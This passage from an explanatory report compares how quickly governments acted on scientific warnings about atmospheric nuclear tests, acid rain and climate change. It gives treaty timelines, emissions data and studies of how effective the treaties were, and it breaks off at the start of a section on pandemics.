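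By the time the study ended in 1970, the committee had collected more than 300,000 teeth. The average St. Louis child born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as a child born in 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. This number can't have helped cause the treaty, though writers often say it did, because children lose their first teeth at about six, so a child born in 1963 had none to give until about 1969. The evidence available before the treaty was weaker. Reiss's first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in children born in the early 1950s. Her husband, Eric Reiss, presented results to the Senate in 1963, after the negotiators had finished.

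The survey also measured exposure, not illness. *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, a University of North Carolina article, notes that the original researchers did not follow up with the donors to see whether they became ill. The survey may have mattered most as publicity. Parents learned from it that the bombs were leaving traces in their own children, which was easier to grasp than an average dose.

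### What happened to the fallout

The average dose from fallout dropped from its peak of 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 to less than 0.006 in the 1990s. Much of the drop came early, because debris stays in the atmosphere for only a little over a year on average. Long-lived radioactive material on the ground declined more slowly. The world's accumulated deposit of strontium-90 peaked between 1967 and 1972, and by 2000 radioactive decay had reduced it by a little under half. Some carbon-14 from the tests will remain for thousands of years.

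The treaty was only partly responsible for this change, since neither superpower had tested a bomb in the atmosphere since December 1962, about seven months before the signing. But both had also stopped in 1958 and then started again. That informal moratorium lasted less than three years, while the treaty's three original parties have kept to its ban on atmospheric tests for 63. The moratorium was harder to keep, though, because it also covered underground tests and so left the military no other way to test.

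France and China conducted 68 atmospheric tests after the treaty, about one in eight of all atmospheric tests ever conducted. France, which had already conducted four in Algeria in 1960 and 1961, conducted 46 in Polynesia between 1966 and 1974, including five safety trials. It moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice. China conducted the other 22 between 1964 and 1980. From 1968 to 1988, Chinese tests were the main source of new strontium-90 reaching the ground in the northern hemisphere, although the amounts were far smaller than in the early 1960s.

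The countries that signed also kept testing, but underground. UNSCEAR, which counts each device separately when several went off at once, lists 1,876 underground tests up to 1998 and 543 in the atmosphere. Most underground tests were small, and all of them together had about a fifth of the explosive power of the atmospheric tests. They released little radiation, although at least 32 in Nevada leaked enough to contaminate land outside the site. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that the treaty even contributed to the arms race by making underground testing routine. The treaty worked well and fast as a public health measure, but it did very little to stop the development of new weapons.

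### The complete ban

Negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and a treaty banning them was not adopted until 33 years later. Formal talks on a complete ban opened in Geneva in 1994, in a conference that worked by consensus. They ended in August 1996 without agreement, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority vote was enough. The Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996.

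The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force. CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) reports that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026. But nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect have not done so. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, but as a signatory it still must not act against the treaty's purpose. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that other countries could cheat undetected and that the ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons.

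Even so, nuclear testing has almost stopped. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017. The treaty's monitoring network works better than its designers expected, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). But on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force.

In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020. China denies this, and the seismic data are inconclusive, so the question that blocked a full ban in 1958 is still open for the smallest explosions. President Trump had already announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what this meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that Trump gave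 the order to the Department of War, but the Department of Energy tests warheads. The energy secretary denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and by late September 2026 there had been none, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Both governments have taken small steps on verification. On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear security agency set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). American and Chinese officials have also discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026).

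## How long did it take to act on acid rain?

In October 1967 the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén warned that air pollution from other European countries was acidifying Scandinavian lakes and killing their fish. Governments signed a convention on the problem 12 years later, but it set no limits. The first binding cuts came in July 1985, almost 18 years after Odén's warning, compared with 13 years for CFCs and nine for atmospheric nuclear tests. European emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause, have since fallen by at least 80%. Many lakes and soils are still recovering.

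### From the chimney to the lake

Coal and oil contain sulphur, which turns into sulphur dioxide when they burn. Some of the gas settles near the chimney. The rest can stay in the air for several days, long enough for the wind to carry it a thousand kilometres or more, and meanwhile it reacts with oxygen and water to form sulphuric acid:

2SO₂ + O₂ + 2H₂O → 2H₂SO₄

This is the overall result of several steps, many of which happen inside cloud droplets. Rain and snow then bring the acid down. Taller chimneys cleaned the air in nearby towns but helped the sulphur travel further.

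The pH scale measures acidity, and each one-point drop means ten times as much acid. Clean rain has a pH of about 5.6. By the 1970s, rain in southern Norway had a pH of about 4.3, which is 20 times as acidic.

Whether acid rain harms a lake depends mostly on the ground around it. Soil particles hold calcium and magnesium, which swap places with the hydrogen in the acid, neutralising it. Soils on limestone have plenty of calcium, but the thin soils on Scandinavian granite have little. Once the calcium runs low, the acid releases aluminium from the soil, which damages fish gills and tree roots.

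The same process makes recovery slow. Suppose a soil starts with 100 units of calcium, gains 1 unit a year from weathering rock and loses 3 to acid rain. After 40 years it has 20 units. If the acid then falls by 80%, the soil loses only 0.6 units a year and gains 0.4 overall, so it needs 200 years to get back to 100. These numbers are invented, but real soils also regain calcium more slowly than they lost it. Lake water improves sooner than the soil does.

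### The warnings

Scientists had noticed acid rain before Odén. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the chemist Robert Angus Smith, who described Manchester's rain in 1852. Eville Gorham worked out much of the science in England and Canada between 1955 and 1963, and said that the work met with a "thundering silence". Odén argued in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, and in a scientific report the next year, that sulphur from the big emitting countries was also acidifying water far away, in other countries. Much of his evidence came from a network of rain collectors that Swedish scientists had set up to study how rain fertilises crops. October 1967 is therefore a reasonable date for the first warning of damage across borders. Starting from Gorham's first studies would add 12 years to the time it took to act.

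Within weeks Sweden raised the matter at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Most members of its air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. According to Grennfelt and colleagues, the Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, changed their minds by pointing out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had drifted between continents.

Sweden made a fuller case at the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm in June 1972. Its study, which Odén helped write, estimated how much of the sulphur falling on Sweden came from abroad. It also predicted that half of Sweden's lakes and rivers would reach a critical level of acidity within 50 years if emission trends continued. The conference report cited the study, but other European governments gave Sweden only partial support.

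Meanwhile, 11 countries joined an OECD project to trace the sulphur. They listed their emissions, sampled air and rain, and used models to work out where the pollution went. In 1977 the project concluded that foreign emissions measurably affected the air in every European country. The best date for the consensus warning is 1977 because the 1972 study, though also an official assessment, came from a government with a stake in the dispute, and Odén co-wrote it. Using 1972 instead would add five years to each interval that starts from the consensus warning.

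| Event | Date | Years after first warning |
|---|---|---|
| First warning (Odén) | October 1967 | 0 |
| Swedish study at the Stockholm conference | June 1972 | 4.7 |
| Consensus warning (OECD) | 1977 | about 10 |
| First binding duty (Geneva convention) | November 1979 | 12.1 |
| Geneva convention enters into force | March 1983 | 15.4 |
| First binding limit (Helsinki Protocol) | July 1985 | 17.7 |
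| Helsinki Protocol enters into force | September 1987 | 19.9 |
| United States–Canada agreement | March 1991 | 23.4 |
| Oslo Protocol | June 1994 | 26.7 |
| Gothenburg Protocol | November 1999 | 32.1 |

Governments took about two years from the consensus warning to accept a general duty, and about eight to accept limits.

### A convention without limits

The convention owed a lot to the Cold War. In 1975 the two blocs signed the Helsinki Final Act, an accord on security and cooperation, and the Soviet Union wanted to follow it with pan-European conferences. In *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), the Soviet negotiator Valentin Sokolovsky recalled that Soviet experts chose acid rain partly because the Nordic countries cared about it. They had also calculated that the European part of the Soviet Union received several times more acid from abroad than it sent west. In 1978 Norway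 and the Soviet Union agreed to press for a convention together.

West Germany, France and Britain objected, and British delegates doubted that acid rain crossed borders at all. Norway and Sweden replied with data showing that several times more sulphur dioxide fell on them than they emitted. The first results from EMEP, a new European monitoring programme, confirmed this at the end of 1978. Sokolovsky recalled that they left the British delegation "in a corner".

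EMEP had started in 1977, with centres in Norway and Moscow. Its most useful product was probably the "blame matrix", a table estimating how much of the sulphur landing in each country comes from each of the others. Scientists from both blocs worked on the programme, so neither side could easily dismiss the results as propaganda. The arrangement lasted until after 2022, when the Western boycott of Russia led the Moscow centre to move to Slovenia.

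But governments couldn't yet work out from the measurements how much to cut, and most did not want to cut much. The convention they signed in Geneva on 13 November 1979 required them only to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce" air pollution. *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy* (Hov and Grennfelt, 2025) quotes the Swedish diplomat Lars Björkbom, who wrote that a large majority of governments on both sides had made sure the obligations would be undemanding.

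### West Germany changes sides

West Germany opposed a convention in 1978, yet in June 1984 it hosted a conference in Munich that called for a binding agreement on emission cuts. It changed its position mainly out of concern for its forests. In 1980 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich, drawing on long-term experiments in the Solling hills, warned that sulphur was releasing aluminium in the soil and threatening forests across Europe. Newspapers printed photographs of dying trees, and *Waldsterben* (forest death) became a national scandal. The government announced in 1982 that it would cut the country's emissions, and in 1983 it imposed strict limits on large power stations.

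West Germany, one of western Europe's largest emitters, now wanted its neighbours to make cuts too. In March 1984 ten countries, including West Germany, France and Canada, promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, argues that this "30% Club" gained political leverage by shaming the governments that stayed out. The Soviet bloc first opposed the target and then backed it. Björkbom thought the bloc changed its position to divide NATO, because the United States and Britain had rejected the cut while many West Germans were protesting against new American missiles.

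The alarm about forests rested on weaker evidence than the warnings about lakes. Surveys found thinning treetops but could not establish that acid rain alone was to blame. A large Norwegian research programme from 1972 to 1980 confirmed the loss of fish but found no significant evidence of damage to Norwegian forests. Grennfelt and colleagues call the forest alarms "often exaggerated". Yet the warning about German trees helped bring about binding cuts in five years, after the well-supported warning about Scandinavian fish had failed to do so for more than a decade.

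### The protocols

The Helsinki Protocol of 8 July 1985 requires each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount that crosses its borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The cross-border option suited a country as large as the Soviet Union, which could focus its cuts on plants near its western border. The United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1987) lists 21 signatories. Britain, the United States, Poland and Spain did not join.

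A flat 30% cut had little to do with how much acid a particular lake could stand. Scientists therefore developed the critical load, an estimate of how much pollution an ecosystem can take without significant harm. The Oslo Protocol of 1994 gave each country its own emissions ceiling, using maps of critical loads and a computer model to find the cheapest cuts. It aimed to close 60% of the gap between actual pollution and critical loads. Britain and Poland, which had not signed the earlier agreement, signed this one.

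The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which also covers nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds, took five and a half years to enter into force. Governments amended it in 2012, but the amended version took force only in October 2019, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission asks EU Council for authorisation to renegotiate protocol*. Governments are now negotiating another revision. AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision* reports that in December 2025 they agreed on frameworks for halving the damage to health and ecosystems by 2040.

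### The United States and Canada

Canada complained about the United States as Sweden did about its neighbours, because about half of the acid falling on eastern Canada came from American sources. By 1972 scientists had reported acid rain in the north-eastern United States and acidified lakes in Ontario. The two governments signed a memorandum of intent in August 1980, but the Reagan administration, which took office the next year, said the science did not yet justify emission cuts.

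Canadian researchers tested the effects of acid rain by adding acid to Lake 223 in Ontario. The Cary Institute, an American ecology research centre, says that photographs of the lake's starving fish and pressure from campaign groups helped to persuade policymakers. Members of the US Congress also toured research sites in Europe.

The deadlock ended in November 1990, when President George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the US Clean Air Act that aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from the 1980 level. Power companies received a limited number of tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Companies that could cut emissions cheaply sold their spare allowances to those that could not, which lowered the total cost.

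The Air Quality Agreement, signed in Ottawa on 13 March 1991, turned this target and a Canadian cap of 3.2 million tonnes a year into international obligations. It came 19 years after the early North American findings and four months after the American law, so it mostly bound the two countries to what they had already decided to do.

### What cut the emissions?

Sulphur emissions in Europe had fallen 60% from their 1980 level by 2004 and at least 80% from their peak by 2019. Emissions in the United States and Canada fell by about 80% between 1980 and 2015. American power plants emitted 15.7 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and less than 1 million in 2022.

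The countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol cut their emissions, but *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) found that the protocol had no discernible effect. The paper used data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994 and accounted for the fact that governments choose whether to join. Without that correction, comparing members with non-members would be misleading, because a country whose emissions were already falling by 4% a year could ratify, change nothing and still look much better than a non-member whose emissions were falling by 1%.

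Later studies disagree about the protocol's effect, mainly because they handle existing trends differently. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, used data on 30 countries from 1960 to 2002 and estimated that the protocol reduced emissions by about 3% a year. Their 2011 version allowed for each country's long-term trend and found no significant effect. Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, argued that this correction hides the effect it is meant to isolate. Isaksen instead compared each ratifying country with a "synthetic" one, a weighted mix of non-ratifying countries whose combined emissions had followed a similar path before 1980. Counting from 1980, ratifiers' emissions were 23% lower than their synthetic counterparts' after five years and 22% lower after ten. Counting from 1987, when the protocol took force,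 the estimated effect was small and statistically insignificant.

The whole gap therefore opened by about 1985, when governments had only just signed the protocol. Isaksen thinks they acted early because the 1979 convention had already made sulphur a target and they may have expected 1980 to be the baseline. But emissions may also have fallen for other reasons, such as France's switch to nuclear power, and Isaksen acknowledges that countries with falling emissions may have been readier to join. The study also leaves out Germany and most of the former communist countries, because reunification and the Soviet collapse would distort the results. It therefore can't test the effect on West Germany, whose change of position greatly helped the talks. In eastern Europe, emissions fell substantially only when communist governments and much of heavy industry collapsed around 1990.

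Defenders of the convention reply that it worked mainly through shared data and pressure. Joint monitoring made it harder to deny responsibility, and regular meetings kept scientists in contact with officials. Grennfelt and colleagues make this case, though some of them took part in the work, so they are hardly neutral. Their argument does reveal a weakness in comparing European countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol with neighbours that didn't. Britain stayed out of that protocol but belonged to the convention, received the same data and later signed the Oslo Protocol. If the convention influenced both groups, the difference between them understates its effect. The 30% target probably changed little, while the convention plausibly sped up cuts in some countries, though nobody has shown by how much.

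### Lakes and soils

Lakes and streams have recovered much more slowly than power stations cut their emissions. Swedish estimates suggest that pollution had acidified about 17% of lakes in 1990 and 10% in 2010. In 2014, Martyn Futter and colleagues reported on 36 sensitive Swedish lakes monitored since 1987. Sulphate had declined, but so had calcium and the other minerals that neutralise acid, which offset part of the improvement. Laudon, Sponseller and Bishop, in *From legacy effects of acid deposition in boreal streams*, also link the lasting effects of acid rain on northern streams to lost calcium. Grennfelt and colleagues expect past emissions to keep affecting ecosystems for decades.

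Fish are an unreliable measure of this recovery. Sweden and Norway have spread crushed limestone in thousands of lakes and rivers to neutralise the acid, and *Acidification of inland waters* reports that this liming has protected fish populations. A limed lake may be full of trout while the soil around it is still badly depleted, and the lake could turn acid again if liming stopped too soon.

The Swedish study of 1972 predicted that half of the country's lakes and rivers would become critically acidic by about 2022. The 10% estimate for 2010 uses a different measure, so the comparison is rough. Even so, much of the benefit of lower emissions probably came from preventing lakes from becoming acidic.

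## How long has binding action on climate change taken, and what has it achieved?

In November 1965, scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson warned that carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas could warm the planet and melt the Antarctic ice. Twenty-six years later, governments adopted a climate convention without binding limits. They first agreed on binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 32 years after the warning. Reaching that point took almost 18 years for acid rain and 13 for CFCs. Kyoto's limits covered only industrialised countries and expired in 2020. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. Greenhouse gas emissions are now roughly 60% higher than in 1992, although they are growing more slowly.

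### From Arrhenius to the IPCC

The Sun warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight in but absorbs some of this radiation, so adding more of the gas makes it harder for heat to escape. IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), a briefing by a Canadian think tank, credits Eunice Newton Foote with demonstrating the gas's effect on air temperature in the mid-1800s. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C.

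Arrhenius wrote his 1896 paper to explain the ice ages. He thought that industry would need thousands of years to add enough carbon dioxide to warm the climate substantially, and that a warmer climate would be pleasant. His paper described a mechanism for warming but didn't identify any harm from it, so it doesn't count as a first warning. Counting it would add 69 years to every interval measured from the first warning.

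By 1965 the chemist Charles David Keeling had recorded seven years of rising carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano. He and four other scientists, led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle, wrote the climate appendix to a pollution report by the President's Science Advisory Committee. They expected about 25% more carbon dioxide by 2000 (the actual rise was about 15%) and wrote that the resulting changes "could be deleterious from the point of view of human beings". But their estimate of the warming ranged from 0.6 to 4°C, and they admitted that computer models could not yet predict the effects. They suggested research into cooling the Earth, for example by scattering reflective particles on the sea, but did not propose burning less fuel.

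In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, examined whether the models could be trusted. Its main subject was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Because each doubling has about the same effect, a simple formula describes the result:

eventual warming = S × log₂(C / C₀)

S is the sensitivity, C is the new concentration and C₀ is the old one. The better models gave values of S between 2 and 3.5°C. The panel looked for a neglected process that could make the warming negligible, found none, and settled on 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. It also warned that the oceans could delay visible warming by decades, so waiting for proof might mean acting too late. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific assessment body, gave the same best estimate of 3°C, with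 a narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

The 1979 report is the best choice for the consensus warning. The 1965 report also came from an official body, but it was itself raising the alarm, and its estimates were very tentative. Counting from 1965 instead would add 14 years to the intervals below. Even after 1979, official advice was mixed. Another academy report in 1983 found reason for "caution, not panic", and recommended research over cuts in fuel use.

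Scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, in October 1985. They pointed out that methane, CFCs and other gases were adding to the warming, so the equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide might come as early as the 2030s. They asked governments to consider a treaty. However, the scientists attended as individuals, and their conclusions were not binding on anyone.

Governments created the IPCC in 1988, and it finished its first assessment in August 1990. The IPCC was certain that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, and predicted that unchecked emissions would warm the planet by 0.3°C per decade (range 0.2 to 0.5°C). Actual warming since then has been near the low end of that range. The IPCC thought that the warming so far could still be natural, and that clear proof of a human cause was unlikely for a decade or more, so IISD overstates the assessment in crediting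 it with showing that emissions had already warmed the planet. The IPCC first reported a "discernible human influence" in 1995, three years after governments had adopted the convention.

| Event | Date | Years after first warning |
|---|---|---|
| First warning (US presidential advisers) | November 1965 | 0 |
| Consensus warning (US National Academy of Sciences) | 1979 | about 14 |
| Villach conference | October 1985 | 19.9 |
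| First IPCC assessment | August 1990 | 24.8 |
| Treaty negotiations begin | February 1991 | 25.3 |
| First binding duty (framework convention) | May 1992 | 26.5 |
| Convention enters into force | March 1994 | 28.4 |
| First binding limit (Kyoto Protocol) | December 1997 | 32.1 |
| Kyoto Protocol enters into force | February 2005 | 39.3 |
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | 50.1 |
| Paris Agreement enters into force | November 2016 | 51.0 |

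Governments took about 13 years from the consensus warning to accept a general duty and 18 to accept limits. Most of the wait for the convention came before the talks, which lasted only 15 months. The treaty dates are adoption dates, and governments began signing each text one to four months later.

### Kyoto's double threshold

European governments wanted the convention to commit rich countries to returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. President George H. W. Bush's administration refused a binding target, so the text gives this only as an "aim". It does require states to report their emissions, adopt climate programmes and cooperate. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* notes that the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify.

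In 1995 governments agreed that the aim was too weak and began negotiating a protocol that would set new limits only for industrialised countries. The Kyoto Protocol required those countries together to cut their average emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5% below the 1990 level. The European Union accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. A country could meet part of its target by buying spare allowances from another.

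Kyoto then took more than seven years to enter into force. Governments reached the required 55 ratifications in May 2002. The second condition, that the ratifying states account for 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions, was much harder to meet, because the United States accounted for 36.1% and President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001. Australia, with 2.1%, also refused to ratify. The remaining states accounted for 61.8%, so the protocol could not enter into force if states with more than 6.8% of emissions also stayed out. Russia, with 17.4%, and Japan, with 8.5%, could therefore each block it alone.

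Japan ratified in 2002, but Russia waited until November 2004. Russian emissions had collapsed with Soviet industry, so the protocol required no cuts from Russia and gave it allowances to sell. President Vladimir Putin could therefore delay ratification to seek other concessions, and the European Union backed Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization in May 2004. The protocol took effect 90 days after Russia ratified.

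The threshold for entry into force caused only part of the delay. Negotiators did not finish the detailed rules on emissions trading and forests until late 2001, and few governments wanted to ratify before then. Months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits, so a lower threshold would have brought the protocol into force sooner, but still without the United States.

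### Why Paris took under a year

The Paris Agreement also needed 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but it counted the whole world's greenhouse gases. By the official figures, China emitted about 20% and the United States 18%. The remaining countries could have reached 55% without them, so no single country could block the agreement. China and the United States joined at the same time, in September 2016. The European Union ratified in October without waiting for all its members to finish, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption.

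Governments hurried to join the Paris Agreement because Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, had promised to pull the United States out. Joining also cost much less than it had under the Kyoto Protocol, because each government wrote its own target. A country pays for its own emissions cuts while the whole world shares the benefit. This tempts governments to leave the effort to others and helps explain why they preferred weak terms.

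American law also shaped the wording. President Barack Obama intended to join without a Senate vote, but bypassing the Senate would have been very hard to defend if the text had set binding emission targets. On the last day in Paris, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" cut their emissions across the whole economy. The French hosts changed this to "should" and announced the change as a technical correction.

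### Which duties bind

Every party to the Paris Agreement must submit a new climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. It must also report its emissions and take domestic measures aimed at meeting its pledge, but the target itself is not binding.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, explained in a unanimous opinion how far these duties go. The *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025) distinguishes obligations of result, which require a state to achieve an outcome, from obligations of conduct, which require its best efforts. Preparing and submitting a pledge is an obligation of result, while carrying it out is one of conduct. So a state that submits no pledge breaks the agreement, but one that promises a 40% cut and manages 25% breaks it only if it didn't try hard enough.

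Governments disagreed about whether a court could review the content of the pledges. The United States and Kuwait argued that nobody could, according to Just Security, an online law journal. The court decided that governments have only limited discretion in setting their pledges. Each pledge must represent the country's highest possible ambition, and all the pledges together must be capable of meeting the agreement's temperature goal. The current pledges fall far short of that standard, though the court did not rule on any particular country.

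Enforcement is weak. IISD points out that advisory opinions do not bind states, and the committee that oversees compliance with the Paris Agreement has no power to punish. The Kyoto Protocol's limits were formally stricter, but they have expired. Governments agreed on a second round of limits for 2013–2020, which took effect on 31 December 2020, the day it ended. The protocol remains in force, as the court noted, but no global treaty now sets a binding numerical cap on any country's total carbon dioxide emissions.

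States can also leave climate agreements. The United States first left Paris on 4 November 2020, the earliest date the agreement allowed, and rejoined in February 2021. The United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2025), records that it gave notice again in January 2025 and left a year later. WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026) reports that in January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the 1992 convention and the IPCC. No other country has announced that it wants to leave the convention. The United States remains bound by it until 27 February 2027, according to a second withdrawal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

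According to the court, a state that left the treaties would still have duties under customary international law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty. This law requires states to cooperate and to prevent significant harm to the climate, and a state outside the treaties has to show that its policies meet this standard. These duties may help in lawsuits, but they cannot replace the regular pledges and reports that the treaties require.

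### Emissions since the treaties

Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the summary of the newest annual assessment by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). World greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They had grown by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year since, Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. Working backwards at these rates gives rough levels for the treaty years:

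| Date | Greenhouse gas emissions (billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent a year) | CO₂ in the air (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 (convention) | about 37 | 356 |
| 1997 (Kyoto) | about 40 | 363 |
| 2015 (Paris) | about 54 | 400 |
| Latest | 58.4 (2025) | 428 (2026) |

It is too soon to say that emissions have peaked. They were about 0.1 billion tonnes lower in 2025 than in 2024, but the uncertainty in the total is 5.5 billion tonnes. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The project attributes the fall partly to solar and wind power and partly to the Iran conflict, which disrupted oil supplies. It expects deforestation and peat fires to more than offset the fall, bringing total carbon dioxide emissions to 43.3 billion tonnes.

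The planet is now about 1.4°C warmer than in the late 19th century. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C, but UNEP now considers it impossible to avoid exceeding 1.5°C. It projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep all their pledges (ABC News, *UN projections say world is losing ground*, 2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had put the figure for kept pledges at 2.3 to 2.5°C. UNEP attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal from the agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. Its most ambitious remaining scenario requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%.

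### Emissions without the treaties

Neither rising emissions nor compliance with targets shows whether the treaties worked. Emissions might have risen faster without them. All the countries that stayed in Kyoto for its first period met their targets, but the former communist ones did so mainly because their economies had collapsed before anyone signed.

In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) tried to isolate the Kyoto Protocol's effect. They compared how emissions changed from 1995 to 2007 in 40 countries, some with Kyoto limits and some without. Because governments chose whether to join, as they had with the sulphur protocol, they needed something that predicts joining Kyoto but shouldn't itself affect emissions. They used membership of the International Criminal Court, since governments that like multilateral treaties tended to join both.

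By this method, Kyoto reduced emissions inside the countries with limits by about 7%. But these countries also imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere. If a German steel mill closes and Germany buys the same steel from China, German emissions fall, but global emissions may not. When the two economists counted imports, the reduction disappeared, and they concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on global emissions. Their estimate may mix Kyoto's effect with that of Europe's own climate policies, because most European countries joined the court. In 2019 Nada Maamoun also found a reduction of about 7%, using a synthetic comparison group similar to Isaksen's for sulphur, but did not count imports.

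Even a real 7% cut by the countries with limits would lower global emissions by less than 2% if those countries produced a quarter of the total. Global emissions were then growing by about that much each year.

National laws seem to have achieved more. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser (2020) compared emissions in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016 as governments passed climate laws. They allowed for differences between countries and for worldwide trends, and found that each new law cut carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. These cuts add up to 38 billion tonnes over the whole period, about one year of world emissions. But governments may pass such laws when cuts are already getting easier, which would exaggerate the estimated effect. The study also can't show how many of the laws exist because of a treaty.

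The Paris Agreement is harder still to assess because almost every country joined, which leaves no good comparison group. UNEP credits it with a key role in lowering projections of future warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*. But solar and wind power have also grown faster than even optimistic forecasts. The agreement probably encouraged some of that growth, though cheaper panels would have cut emissions without it.

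### Why warming outlasts emission cuts

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that the warming depends mainly on the total amount people have ever emitted. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. At the present 43.3 billion tonnes a year, this means:

43.3 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 ≈ 0.02°C a year, or 0.2°C per decade

If the world halved its emissions tomorrow, it would still warm by about 0.1°C per decade. Warming stops only at around net zero, when people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. But methane breaks down in about twelve years, so cutting methane emissions can lower temperatures fairly soon.

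Temperatures do not fall much after net zero because two slow processes roughly cancel out. The oceans and forests keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet, but the deep ocean is still warming in response to the surface, so it takes up less heat each year and leaves more in the air. Charney's formula gives a rough estimate of how much warming the ocean is delaying. Carbon dioxide is now 54% above its pre-industrial level. If the concentration stayed there, a sensitivity of 3°C would eventually mean 3 × log₂(1.54) ≈ 1.9°C of warming.

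Even in UNEP's most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C. Bringing it back to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. New trees remove roughly 2 billion tonnes a year, but permanent deforestation releases twice as much. The Global Carbon Project calculates that all other methods together remove less each year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes. At that rate, those methods would take more than 140,000 years to remove 320 billion tonnes.

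Ice sheets and coral reefs may not recover even if the temperature comes back down. Even small rises in sea level matter for low-lying islands. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports that the 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise expected by 2050 could double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific.

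## How quickly have states acted on pandemic warnings?

When COVID-19 appeared in December 2019, governments already had binding rules on how to report and handle an outbreak. They had spent ten years revising those rules, and the revision had been in force for twelve. Most of them still did little in February 2020, when action would have saved the most lives. They have since amended the rules and adopted a new treaty, but the treaty can't be signed until they finish its annex. Pandemics therefore involve two separate delays, one in writing rules between outbreaks, which takes years, and one in responding to an outbreak, when governments have only days or weeks to act.

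### Forty years of cholera conferences

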